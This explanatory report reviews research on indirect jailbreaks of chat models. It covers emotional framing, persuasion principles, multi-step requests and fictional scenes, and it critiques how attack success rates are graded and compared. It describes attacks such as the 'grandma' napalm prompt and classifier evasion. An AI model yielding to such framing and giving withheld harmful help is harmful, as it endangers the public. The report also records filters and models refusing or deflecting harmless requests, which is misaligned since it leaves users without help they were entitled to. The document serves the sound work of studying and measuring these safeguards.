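# Indirect Jailbreaks of Chat Models: Emotional Framing, Multi-Step Requests and the Delay Before a Fix

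## Direct and indirect jailbreaks, and how their success is measured

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a chat model so that it gives help its safeguards should withhold. Chat models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, are large language models that answer typed messages. The companies that build them prohibit some kinds of help, such as writing working malware. Early jailbreaks were ready-made texts that circulated online, the most famous being "Do Anything Now". Researchers later wrote programs to produce such texts. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares 17 methods, some handmade and some automatic.

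Many of these methods openly attack the model's rules. An indirect jailbreak changes the setting of the request without mentioning the rules. The user may appeal to emotion, tell a personal story, approach the subject gradually, or place the harmful step inside a longer ordinary task. Reports often describe indirect jailbreaks as more successful than direct ones, but the significance of that result depends on how the researchers counted successes and what comparison they used.

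### Where a chat product can refuse

The developer trains the model, and the deployer, which may be another company, offers it to users in a product. Together they can stop a harmful reply at several points.

Refusal training changes the model itself, teaching it to decline certain requests. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes training Claude to turn down harmful illegal requests and to recognise attempts to obtain malicious code. Deployers can add written instructions, usually in a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation. A bank might use one to keep its assistant to questions about accounts. Anthropic also suggests that deployers restrict users to a limited set of prompts, or the model to a fixed body of documents.

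Safety classifiers are separate models that read requests or replies and block those they judge harmful. Anthropic can also add instructions in the middle of a conversation to steer the reply, and in its Claude Fable 5 model, requests that the classifiers flag as concerning cybersecurity, biology or chemistry go to a weaker model, as *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* explains. Classifiers miss some harmful requests and flag some harmless ones. A harmless request that a safeguard blocks is a false positive. Harmless requests can also be rerouted by mistake. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in June 2026 the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model.

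Account monitoring covers more than one exchange. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and searches the summaries for misuse that shows only in aggregate. It can then warn the user or close the account. OpenAI lists much the same layers for GPT-6 Astra, with stricter handling of accounts it considers higher-risk. This arrangement is usually called defence-in-depth, a term also used in the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025). A classifier may still block a jailbreak that gets past refusal training, and an attacker who gets past both may still lose the account.

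### Plain requests, overt jailbreaks and indirect jailbreaks

The differences are easier to see with a harmless prohibition, such as a rule that a model must not multiply. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained or instructed models to refuse school mathematics, among other subjects, because an answer in mathematics is either right or wrong, while the usefulness of a harmful answer is hard to judge.

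A user can ask for the same forbidden product, 17 times 23, through a plain request, a direct jailbreak or an indirect jailbreak. In a direct jailbreak, the user tells the model that its rules no longer apply, or puts the multiplication into a code in the hope that the safeguards will miss it. In an indirect jailbreak, the user might describe the shame of failing an exam and how much the answer would mean, or ask for a complete catering budget that includes 23 meals at 17 euros each.

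An indirect jailbreak can take one message or several, and one that takes several is also a multi-turn attack. In task decomposition, the user splits a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, between harm that is visible in an explicit request and harm that emerges from the broader context.

Some methods fit more than one category. In PAIR, an automated technique that appears in many of the studies below, one model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. The rewrites can include emotional manipulation, fiction and role play, so a success rate for PAIR combines several approaches and doesn't show how well an emotional appeal works alone.

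Indirect prompt injection is a different problem from an indirect jailbreak, despite the similar name. In an indirect injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page, an email or a document, and the model reads them while working for a user who doesn't know they are there. The user is the likely victim, whereas in an indirect jailbreak the user is seeking the forbidden help. Papers use these terms loosely. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes "prompt injections" among techniques that users apply to their own requests. "Direct" is also ambiguous, since Chu and colleagues use "direct attack" for running a jailbreak separately on each question and each model, with the disguise fully in place.

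### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of target requests, for which a grader judges that the model gave the forbidden help. If a researcher tries each of 50 requests ten times and every request succeeds once, the rate is 10% of attempts but 100% of requests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that most published rates count requests, although the measure is named for attacks.

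A high success rate is weak evidence of danger if the test includes requests that few people would forbid. Chu and colleagues assembled 160 forbidden questions and had two people check that each broke a provider's policy, yet they found that Meta's Llama 3 answered 39% of them even when asked plainly, with no jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some of the questions were ones few people would forbid, such as how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten questions about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless.

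Graders disagree even more. The simplest method searches the reply for stock phrases of refusal and counts everything else as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, proposed a grader that asks whether the reply would be of use to the person who wanted it. A language model marks whether the reply is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

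(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Souly and colleagues compared this with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase-matching overstated success by 0.48 on average and their grader by 0.01.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 requests each, and graded the results in three ways. The averages below show how much the choice of grader can change a result.

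| How the request was put | No refusal phrase found | Trained harm classifier | Usefulness grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |
| Translation into a rare language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranks first under two of the graders and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of one model's final replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which explains why phrase-matching failed. This does not show that the usefulness grader is right in every case, because the team used a different model from the one Souly and colleagues had checked against human judgments.

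A grader's errors can also create a difference where none exists. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected rate as

(true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α)),

where α is the real success rate. Here a false positive is a failed attack that the grader counts as a success. Take two models that both yield to half of all attacks. A grader that recognises 90% of real successes on one model, and wrongly counts 30% of failures, will report 60%. If the corresponding figures on the other model are 76% and 16%, it will report 46%. The grader is correct 80% of the time on both.

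Measuring a jailbreak's success requires a rule for partial help. *Breaking the Code* (2025), a test of AI agents that write software, reports how often the agent complied with the same set of requests, how often the product was harmful, how often the code was free of syntax errors, and how often it ran. Each rate includes only cases that passed the previous steps, so a paper that measures only compliance will report the highest number. Conversations are harder to grade because each reply may look harmless on its own. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) grade the conversation as a whole, so three partial answers that add up to a working tool count as the tool. They also ignore cover stories and judge a request inside a piece of fiction by what it asks for.

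Finally, many tests cover only the model, without any filters. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) added filters on requests and replies, and nearly every attack it tried was detectable by at least one filter. Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, succeeded on 43% of requests against OpenAI's GPT-4o without filters. With the filter LlamaGuard in place, only 4% of attempts passed both checks, including some that the model might have refused anyway. Another filter, InjecGuard, let 48% through.

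A filter can lower an attack's success rate but also block harmless requests. Chu and colleagues found that the filter PromptGuard cut the success rate of one leading attack to 0%, but when Xin and colleagues gave PromptGuard 417 harmless requests on sensitive topics, it flagged every one. LlamaGuard flagged 6%. Filters can also be evaded. Zhu and colleagues report an automated method that evaded Anthropic's deployed classifiers in 92% to 100% of cases. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, found that results from single-message tests did not predict results from longer conversations for any of the six models.

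### Repeated tries

Chat models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can fail once and succeed the next time. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)^k. With p = 4.9%, a figure from research on emotional appeals in a single message, the chance that ten tries all fail is 0.951^10, or about 0.61. Repetition alone therefore raises the chance of at least one success from 4.9% to about 39%.

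Real tries are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Requests differ in difficulty. An average success rate of 4.9% could mean that every request has that chance, but it could also mean that 4.9% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, in which case ten tries achieve no more than one. An attacker who learns from each refusal and rewords the request will succeed more often than the formula predicts. Within one conversation, the earlier refusals are also part of the model's input for each new try. In a monitored product, the deployer may suspend the account before the tenth try.

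Chouldechova and colleagues show the effect of difficulty by testing two versions of Llama 2, an older Meta model. They sent each of 100 plain requests 49 times under each of 49 settings. The average success rate for a single try stayed near 20% under most settings. The share of requests that succeeded at least once rose as they made the replies more random, because many requests that had almost never worked gained a small chance of success.

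Some published comparisons are misleading because one jailbreak had more tries than another. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. Its own method had 392 tries at each request, with the most promising reply selected, while the rival had one. At 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success. When the team sent plain requests to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness set very high, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88%, though with a somewhat different grader.

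Nguyen and colleagues repeated plain requests 100 times at an ordinary level of randomness. The share of requests with at least one success was 100% by phrase-matching, 80% by the trained classifier, 50% by the usefulness grader and about 42% by an informal reading by hand. Grading errors accumulate with repeated tries, as successes do. A grader that wrongly passes 1% of replies has a 63% chance of wrongly passing at least one of 100 replies.

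An attacker's freedom to adjust the method has a similar effect. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes that researchers report the gap between an attack's best result and its average across all tested settings, and the share of requests that succeed under at least one setting. Readers can't work out either figure from the best setting's result alone.

### The quality of jailbroken replies

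A model may comply and still give a bad answer. Souly and colleagues found early evidence of this by applying 37 jailbreaks to ordinary exam questions, which GPT-4o had no reason to refuse. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to lower its exam scores. They saw the same pattern when they asked a model without safety training forbidden questions.

Nikolić and colleagues measured the loss with the mathematics problems described above, whose answers anyone can check. Their "jailbreak tax" is the fraction of normal accuracy that disappears:

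(normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy.

Accuracy under a jailbreak is measured only on replies in which the jailbreak overcame the refusal. On school problems, a Llama 3.1 model normally answered 94% correctly. Under PAIR the tax reached 91%, which left roughly 8% correct. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, and the team found no clear relation between how often a method worked and how much accuracy was lost. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related method obtained answers more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss of accuracy across the attacks was 26%.

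Larger models did no better in that study, but newer evidence suggests that more capable models keep more of their accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues, at Anthropic, tried 28 jailbreaks on Claude models with five sets of mostly biological questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, and the much stronger Opus 4.6, at its maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. Accuracy fell more on questions that need several steps of reasoning than on recall questions. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 used ciphers, which a weaker model may fail to decode, so the averages mainly describe overt jailbreaks. For the others, which included role play, the loss was in single digits for every model more capable than Haiku. Defenders therefore can't assume that a jailbroken reply will be useless, especially when the request is in ordinary language.

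### The comparison behind "more successful"

The claim that an indirect jailbreak works better means different things depending on whether it is compared with a plain request or an overt jailbreak. If it succeeds more often than a plain request, that shows that the new context weakens the safeguards. The claim that it weakens them more than an overt jailbreak does is stronger and needs its own test. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that researchers also give the unmodified request as many tries as the attack, under the same settings, and report the results for a single try.

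In their own results, persuasive rewording succeeded on 22% of requests to Llama 2 when scored by the usefulness grader, against 0% for plain requests and 18% for an overt method that appends a computer-generated string of characters. The lead over the overt method is two requests out of 50, and persuasion had five tries at each request while the other two had one. On Vicuna, another small model, persuasion succeeded on 100% of requests, plain requests on 24% and the overt method on 34%. That gap is far wider, but the number of tries was just as unequal. On Llama 2, the plain request reached 50% when repeated 100 times, more than double the result for persuasion.

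## Emotional appeals in a single message

The best-known emotional jailbreak is the "grandma" prompt of April 2023. A user of the chat platform Discord told its OpenAI-based chatbot, Clyde, how much they missed their dead grandmother, and asked it to play her telling a bedtime story about making napalm. Kotaku reported the exchange after it appeared on Mastodon. Clyde gave users instructions for napalm, methamphetamine and malware, according to the OECD's *Discord's AI Chatbot Clyde Tricked into Sharing Dangerous Instructions via 'Grandma Exploit'* (2023), an entry in a public register of AI incidents.

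Variants soon followed. Gizmodo Australia quoted a user who could not get the idea to work on ChatGPT at first and then added another layer of fiction, a film script. Deseret News, citing The Independent, reported that OpenAI claimed to have fixed the loophole. In September 2023, the dead grandmother story still worked on a different product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, with a different request. Griffin (2023), in *A dead gradma story fooled Bing chat into helping solve a CAPTCHA*, describes how the chatbot refused to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, then solved it once the user told the story.

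These accounts each describe a single success and don't count failures, so they give no success rate. They also don't show which part of the prompt mattered. Kotaku and CyberArk's *Operation Grandma* credited the role play, while other researchers credited the grief. The prompt contains both, along with a piece of fiction, and nobody can separate their effects from one conversation.

### Forty techniques of persuasion

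In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) classed the grandma prompt as an emotional appeal and asked whether other everyday persuasion would work too. They compiled 40 techniques in 15 groups from research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing. The emotional group consists of positive emotional appeal, negative emotional appeal and storytelling. The list also includes logical appeal, the endorsement of an authority, compliments, time pressure and threats. They defined each technique and gave an example of how it might persuade someone to stop smoking.

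The team then needed a way to rewrite harmful requests in bulk. GPT-4 was unreliable because it sometimes turned the request into a harmless one, so they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 120 examples, three for each technique. The fine-tuned model took a plain request and the name of a technique and returned a persuasive version of the request.

The first experiment tested GPT-3.5 on 42 harmful requests covering 14 areas that OpenAI's policy restricted. The paraphraser wrote 20 versions of each request for each technique, for a total of 33,600 prompts. GPT-4 graded the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. GPT-3.5 refused the plain requests but gave some harmful replies to the persuasive versions in every area.

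Logical appeal and authority endorsement worked better than emotional appeal or any other technique, succeeding more than 60% of the time in some areas. Threats worked poorly. Negative emotional appeal was more effective on requests about political campaigning than on requests for unlicensed legal advice, while logical appeal was more effective on the legal requests. The ranking of techniques therefore depends partly on which requests researchers choose.

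The famous figure comes from a second experiment, which used 50 other requests and five models. Zeng and colleagues retrained the paraphraser on 230 prompts that had succeeded in the first experiment. For each request, they tried one technique after another, each in a new conversation, until GPT-4 classified one as a success. A trial was one run through all 40 techniques, and each request was allowed up to ten trials, or 400 tries. In the end, 92% of the requests succeeded against Llama 2 and GPT-4, and 94% against GPT-3.5.

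After three trials, or up to 120 tries, persuasion's success rates were 68% on Llama 2, 86% on GPT-3.5 and 88% on GPT-4. PAIR, the automated rewriting method, reached 30%, 42% and 54% on the same models. An overt jailbreak that appends a computer-generated string of characters reached 16%, 86% and 0%. Persuasion thus did far better than the overt method on Llama 2 and GPT-4, and equally well on GPT-3.5. The overt method was at a disadvantage on OpenAI's models because the team had to generate the strings on open models and reuse them.

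The comparison did not include plain requests repeated as many times. Nguyen and colleagues later found that repetition alone got Llama 2 to comply with half of their own plain requests.

By contrast, persuasion succeeded on none of the 50 requests in three trials with either Claude 1 or Claude 2. Zeng and colleagues suggested that Anthropic's use of AI feedback in training might be the reason, but they did not test this. When the team tried handmade prompts built on fictional scenarios and unusual roles, 376 of 3,850 attempts (about 10%) succeeded with Claude 2, compared with 16 with Claude 1.

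The team also argued that more capable models may be easier to persuade, because GPT-4 complied sooner than GPT-3.5. But the differences are too small to support a trend. The models differed by one request out of 50 after three trials, and after ten trials GPT-3.5 had complied with one more request than GPT-4.

### Prompts from online communities

For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) used software to collect suspected jailbreaks from Discord, Reddit, GitHub and security forums between January and May 2025. After discarding unreadable files and near-duplicates, they had 198 prompts, 85 of them from Discord. They altered each prompt in 71 ways. Some alterations were psychological, such as adding emotional manipulation or a claim of expertise. Others encoded the text or surrounded it with harmless filler. They sent the altered prompts to nine commercial models, four from OpenAI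 and five from Anthropic.

The researchers sorted the replies into four classes. The models plainly refused 52.9% of the time and produced harmful content 2.0% of the time. Another 44.9% of replies were "neutral", meaning partly compliant or ambiguous, and 0.2% were technical errors. A keyword filter classified the clear cases, and people reviewed the doubtful ones.

Emotional manipulation succeeded in 4.9% of attempts, the highest rate among the techniques that Gasmi and colleagues list. Base64, which encodes text as an unreadable string of letters and digits, succeeded in 2.7%. ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, succeeded in 1.2%. With 198 prompts and nine models, each technique had about 1,780 attempts, so these rates correspond to roughly 87, 48 and 21 successes.

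The authors' conclusion that psychological manipulation is the dominant threat seems too strong for their figures. Padding a prompt with harmless, irrelevant text succeeded 4.4% of the time, only about nine successes fewer than emotional manipulation. Much of the effect of emotional appeals may therefore come from changing or lengthening the prompt.

The comparison also includes no plain requests. The prompts were suspected jailbreaks before anyone altered them, and some may already have contained role play or a sad story. The 4.9% is therefore the success rate of emotional manipulation added to suspected jailbreaks. Judging how much the emotion contributed would require the success rate of the same 198 prompts unaltered.

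### Why the rates are so far apart

One study gives a success rate above 90% and the other a rate below 5%, but they measured different things.

| | Zeng and colleagues | Gasmi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | 50 plain harmful requests | 198 prompts shared online |
| Technique | Any of 40 kinds of persuasion | Emotional manipulation only |
| Tries behind the rate | Up to 400 per request | One per prompt and model |
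| Models | Llama 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Nine OpenAI and Anthropic models, up to Claude 4 |
| Counted as success | Harmfulness of 5 out of 5 | Harmful content, excluding partial or ambiguous replies |
| Result | 92% to 94% of requests | 4.9% of attempts |

The number of tries makes the largest difference. If every try had the same independent chance p of success, a rate of 92% after 400 tries would require

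1 − (1 − p)^400 = 0.92,

which gives a p of only 0.6%. In the other direction, a technique that works 4.9% of the time would succeed at least once in 40 independent tries with a probability of 87%. A single trial in the earlier study had that many tries.

Repetition is only part of the explanation, however. Against GPT-4, persuasion succeeded on 88% of requests after 120 tries and only 92% after 400. If every request had been equally likely to succeed, the rate would have been almost 100% by the end. Most requests must have been fairly easy, while a few failed almost every time. The first experiment supports this, since some techniques succeeded on GPT-3.5 more than 60% of the time in certain areas. A single persuasive prompt therefore probably did better on typical requests in 2023 than the 4.9% found in the later study.

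*PrompTrend* contains a smaller example of the same problem. Gasmi and colleagues report a success rate of 2.0% overall, but 11.3% for low-risk prompts and 16.9% for moderate-risk ones. The higher rates are based on 22,152 tests, exactly a ninth of the study's 199,368 runs. The study tested nine models, so the higher rates probably count a prompt as successful if it worked on any of them.

The prompts also differed in quality. Zeng and colleagues' paraphraser was trained on 230 successful prompts and wrote new text for every request, much as a persistent attacker would. Gasmi and colleagues applied standard alterations to public prompts, which the developers of the targeted models could also find. Gasmi and colleagues' result better indicates what happens when a user copies a prompt from a forum.

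Developers had also had time to respond. CHATS Lab, which hosts the persuasion project, says that the team informed Meta and OpenAI before publication and that the prompts may no longer work. However, newer models were not always safer. Claude resisted persuasion completely in the 2023 tests, but in 2025 Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest rate for emotional manipulation, 11.2%. GPT-4.5 had the lowest overall rate of the nine models, 0.6%.

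Grading probably explains less of the gap, at least on Zeng and colleagues' side, because their threshold was strict enough that a reply scoring 4 counted as a failed jailbreak. The large neutral class in *PrompTrend* is more of a concern. If one in ten of those replies contained help that the model should have withheld, the overall rate would rise from 2.0% to 6.5%.

### Differences between models

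Gasmi and colleagues found that only 16.9% of their alterations succeeded more than 2% of the time across several families of models. Prompts from Discord, about half of them psychological, succeeded more often on Claude models (3.9%) than on OpenAI's (1.6%). Prompts from GitHub were mostly technical and succeeded more often on OpenAI's models (1.8%) than on Claude models (0.9%).

Alizadeh Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and their co-authors (2025) studied such differences directly in *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*. They used seven principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini: authority, reciprocity, commitment, social proof (the tendency to do what others do), liking, scarcity and unity (the pull of a shared identity). They had a model without safeguards rewrite 520 harmful requests according to each principle, then sent the results to six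 open models. They counted a request as successful if any of its seven versions succeeded.

That rule allowed seven tries with persuasion but only one with the plain request. The last column below applies the formula for repeated tries to the rates for plain requests. The results are upper bounds because requests differ in difficulty.

| Model | Plain request, one try | Any of seven persuasive versions | Most that seven plain tries could reach |
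|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 19.4% | 71.7% | 78% |
| Llama 2 | 1.5% | 27.7% | 10% |
| Llama 3 | 20.0% | 45.8% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.1% | 30.4% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.4% | 66.0% | 81% |
| Phi-4 | 0.8% | 29.4% | 5% |

On Llama 2, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, persuasion worked better than repeated attempts alone could have. On the other three models, the extra attempts might account for the entire increase.

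The team also measured success by checking for stock refusal phrases, which tends to exaggerate the success rate. When they scored the usefulness of responses from 0 to 1, using the method of Souly and colleagues, Llama 3 averaged 0.079 for persuasive requests and 0.019 for plain ones. Persuasion raised the score on every model, but many of the apparent successes on Llama 3 must have been nearly worthless to an attacker.

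Each model's "fingerprint" is the order of the seven principles when ranked by usefulness. Scarcity did best on Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3, authority on Gemma 3 and Phi-4, and unity on DeepSeek-R1. Authority came last on Llama 3, while reciprocity came last on the other five. Because every model received the same prompts, the quality of the rewriting can't explain these differences. Chance might explain some of them, particularly on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi-4, where scores were so low that small changes could alter the ranking.

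Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam also tested Zeng and colleagues' logical appeal by itself. It succeeded on 34% to 73% of requests to the four newer models, so persuasion still worked on open models in 2025. On four of the six models, it did better than the best of Cialdini's seven principles. Persuasion using the seven principles did better than the overt method of appending characters on all six models, but worse than PAIR on five.

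The most effective technique also changes with language. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) tested persuasive requests about physical harm in Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Punjabi. Misrepresentation, in which the user lies about who they are or why they are asking, succeeded more often than logical appeal in all four languages on both Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o mini. In Hindi, logical appeal succeeded 57% of the time on Llama 3.3 and 18% on GPT-4o mini.

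### Positive framing

Most emotional jailbreaks draw on sadness or fear. Song, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dagger Behind Smile*, proposed that models respond more readily when a request looks positive. They placed each harmful request inside a fictional scene in which a villain demands the information and is defeated. A second message asked for a fuller answer. The figures below come from this two-message version, so they do not strictly measure the effect of a single emotional message.

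The study compared the same scene with and without its happy ending on 520 requests. Adding the ending raised the success rate from 58% to 90% on GPT-4o, from 51% to 68% on Llama 3.3 70B and from 70% to 82% on Gemini Pro. On three smaller models, the scene succeeded more than 93% of the time even without the ending, which left little room for improvement. GPT-4 graded the replies for harmfulness, and the study counted a score of 4 or 5 as success, a looser standard than Zeng and colleagues used.

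Song and colleagues also asked each model whether the prompts were negative in sentiment. GPT-4o classified all of them as negative without the happy ending and 17% as negative with it. Song and colleagues conclude that the positive mood misleads the model. But the happy ending also changes the plot by making the villain's plan fail, which gives the model a reason to treat the dangerous passage as harmless. Testing a cheerful ending in which the plan succeeds would help to separate the two explanations. Even without a happy ending, the fictional scene drew harmful answers to at least half of the requests on every model, so fiction accounts for much of the method's success.

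### Separating emotion from other persuasion

Classifications of jailbreaks rarely give emotional appeals their own category. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) groups them with flattery, appeals to past cooperation and claims that the model has already answered the same request. A success rate for that category would be weak evidence of how well emotional appeals work on their own.

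Zeng and colleagues took more care, having three people check 240 of their prompts. The checkers found that 93% used the intended technique and that no more than 10% involved any one type of role play or invented scenario. Yet one of the team's examples of an emotional appeal combines an account of suffering with a claim that the answer will support safety research. If a model complies with such a prompt, the stated purpose may have mattered more than the suffering.

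A change of tone is easier to study because the request can stay nearly the same. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) rewrote harmful requests in 11 styles and sent them to 16 models. They report increases in success rate of up to 57 percentage points over neutral wording, but for that figure they appear to count a request as successful if any of the 11 styles worked. The rates for individual styles are far lower. On 200 requests from HarmBench, a common test set, their results for neutral wording average 10.4% across the 16 models. Fearful wording (13.2%) and compassionate wording (12.2%) did slightly better, sad wording (9.8%) did no better, and pleading (4.7%) did worse.

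On a set of requests collected from online jailbreaks, every style scored between 9.7% and 12.8%, while neutral wording averaged 32%. The comparison is tentative because the gap is so wide that Panda and Rai may have calculated the two kinds of rate differently.

The cleanest test is *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, November 2026), which placed a first-person statement of distress before each request and left the request itself unchanged. It used harmful and harmless requests and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Neither model gave substantive help with any harmful request in its plain form. With the distress added, Llama still gave none, and Qwen gave substantive help with 0.5% of the harmful requests.

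Replies to the harmless requests changed much more. The share of these requests that received no real answer rose from 18.2% to 21.4% on Llama and from 5.7% to 22.9% on Qwen. In one example, the model comforted the user and ignored the question. For these two models, distress mainly caused unhelpful replies to harmless requests. A deployer that made its model more suspicious of emotional language could make that problem worse.

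The result may not apply to large commercial models or to prompts with a better story. The statements that Miao and colleagues added expressed a feeling but gave the model no particular reason to answer, whereas the grandma prompt made answering a way to comfort someone. To isolate the effect of emotion in a prompt like that, researchers would need to compare it with an unemotional story of similar length that gives an equally good reason to answer. None of these teams did so, although experiments at the Wharton School tested other kinds of persuasion against matched controls.

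## The Wharton experiments on persuasion

A team at the Wharton School's Generative AI Labs, with Robert Cialdini as a co-author, ran two large studies of Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion, which Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam also applied to open models. Both studies used matched controls, which are prompts that resemble the persuasive ones in length, tone and context but leave out or neutralise the persuasive element.

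### The preliminary study

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) ran 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They asked the model to insult the user in half of the conversations and to explain how to make a regulated drug in the other half. For each request, they tested each of seven persuasion principles in 1,000 persuasive conversations and 1,000 controls. A language model graded each reply as compliant or not. GPT-4o mini complied in 33.4% of the controls and 72.1% of the persuasive conversations.

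Of the 14 combinations of principle and request, 13 showed a significant rise in the success rate. The exception was the drug request combined with liking, a principle that relies on praise and similarity. The persuasive version praised the model, the control praised human beings in general, and both politely asked for a favour. The control succeeded 99.9% of the time, so praising the model could hardly raise the rate further. The bare question about the drug, which served as the control for a different principle, succeeded only 0.7% of the time, so a few polite words that the team treated as neutral made a difference of 99 percentage points.

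The study reports only the difference between each persuasive prompt and its matched control, so that increase does not appear in the results. Without the control, the entire increase would have looked like an effect of flattery.

The team also tested three other insults and two other drugs in 70,000 further conversations. Persuasion raised compliance by an average of 28 percentage points in these conversations, compared with 39 in the original set.

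### The main study

The journal PNAS published the main study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), in May 2026. It tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three had reasoning switched on, so they worked through the request in writing before answering. Every conversation asked for help with making a regulated substance.

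The team chose the substances from the US federal drug schedules and a government list of regulated chemicals, grouping the entries by pharmacological category. They ran a pilot on every candidate without persuasion and excluded those that the models always refused or always helped with. They then drew one substance from each of six categories.

The team wrote one persuasive prompt and one control for each of seven principles. They tested both versions on three models with six substances, which made 252 combinations. They ran 500 conversations for each combination, or 126,000 in total.

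Newer models often hedge, so the team replaced the yes-or-no grade with three levels. A refusal counted as no compliance. A reply that named the ingredients but withheld details such as quantities or temperatures counted as partial compliance, and one that gave a substantive method with such details counted as full compliance. Dolan (2026) explains in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* that the headline rates include partial compliance. They therefore overstate how often a user would have received a complete method. The grades are based on whether a reply contained the details, which is easier to judge than whether the chemistry would work.

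A language model assigned the grades. Human raters checked 70 conversations, about one in 1,800, and their ratings had a correlation of about 0.73 with the model's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That leaves room for a fair number of errors, but errors alone probably did not produce the lift. If the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on persuasive and control conversations, the formula of Chouldechova and colleagues gives

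measured lift = real lift × (true positive rate − false positive rate).

The expression in brackets cannot exceed 1, so such mistakes make a real increase look smaller. They could exaggerate it only if persuasion changed the replies in a way that misled the grader, for example by making an evasive answer sound more technical.

### Compliance by principle

Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% overall. Each row below pools 18,000 conversations across the three models and six substances.

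| Principle | What the persuasive version uses | Control | Persuasive | Lift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The standing of an expert | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Commitment | An easier request that the model has already granted | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | A favour to the model | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| Scarcity | A shortage of time | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Social proof | The behaviour of other people | 57% | 76% | 19 |
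| Unity | A shared identity or family tie | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| All seven | | 35.3% | 51.3% | 16 |

All seven principles raised compliance by a statistically significant amount. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of those increases were significant. However, commitment accounts for about a third of the total increase. The other six principles raised compliance by an average of about 12 points, from 34% to 46%.

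Based on the pooled rates, persuasion raised the odds of compliance by a factor of 1.9 and the probability of compliance by a factor of 1.45. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, slightly overstated the increase when it wrote that persuasion more than doubled the odds.

### Comparison with a plain request

Compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% to 57%, although they all asked the same three models about the same six substances. Wording that the team treated as neutral therefore shifted compliance by up to 38 points, slightly more than the strongest persuasion principle did.

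In the example that Meincke and colleagues publish, the control for commitment is the question with nothing added, so it can serve as a plain request. It got at least partial help 47% of the time, more than the persuasive versions of authority, liking, reciprocity and unity. The persuasive versions of the six principles other than commitment averaged 46%, so a user who simply asked would have done about as well as one who used a typical persuasive message.

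The team did not design the study for this comparison, which depends on the published example being typical of the other substances. But the comparison explains some of the larger increases in compliance. In the examples for authority and unity, the control describes a short scene in which a stranger asks the question. Those controls reached only 25% and 23%, about half the rate for the bare question. When the stranger became a family member, compliance rose to 45%, reversing most of that drop.

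On the older model, GPT-4o mini, the plain question about the drug succeeded 0.7% of the time. All seven persuasive versions did clearly better, from 17.5% for social proof to 100% for commitment. On the three newer models, only commitment, social proof and scarcity clearly beat the plain request.

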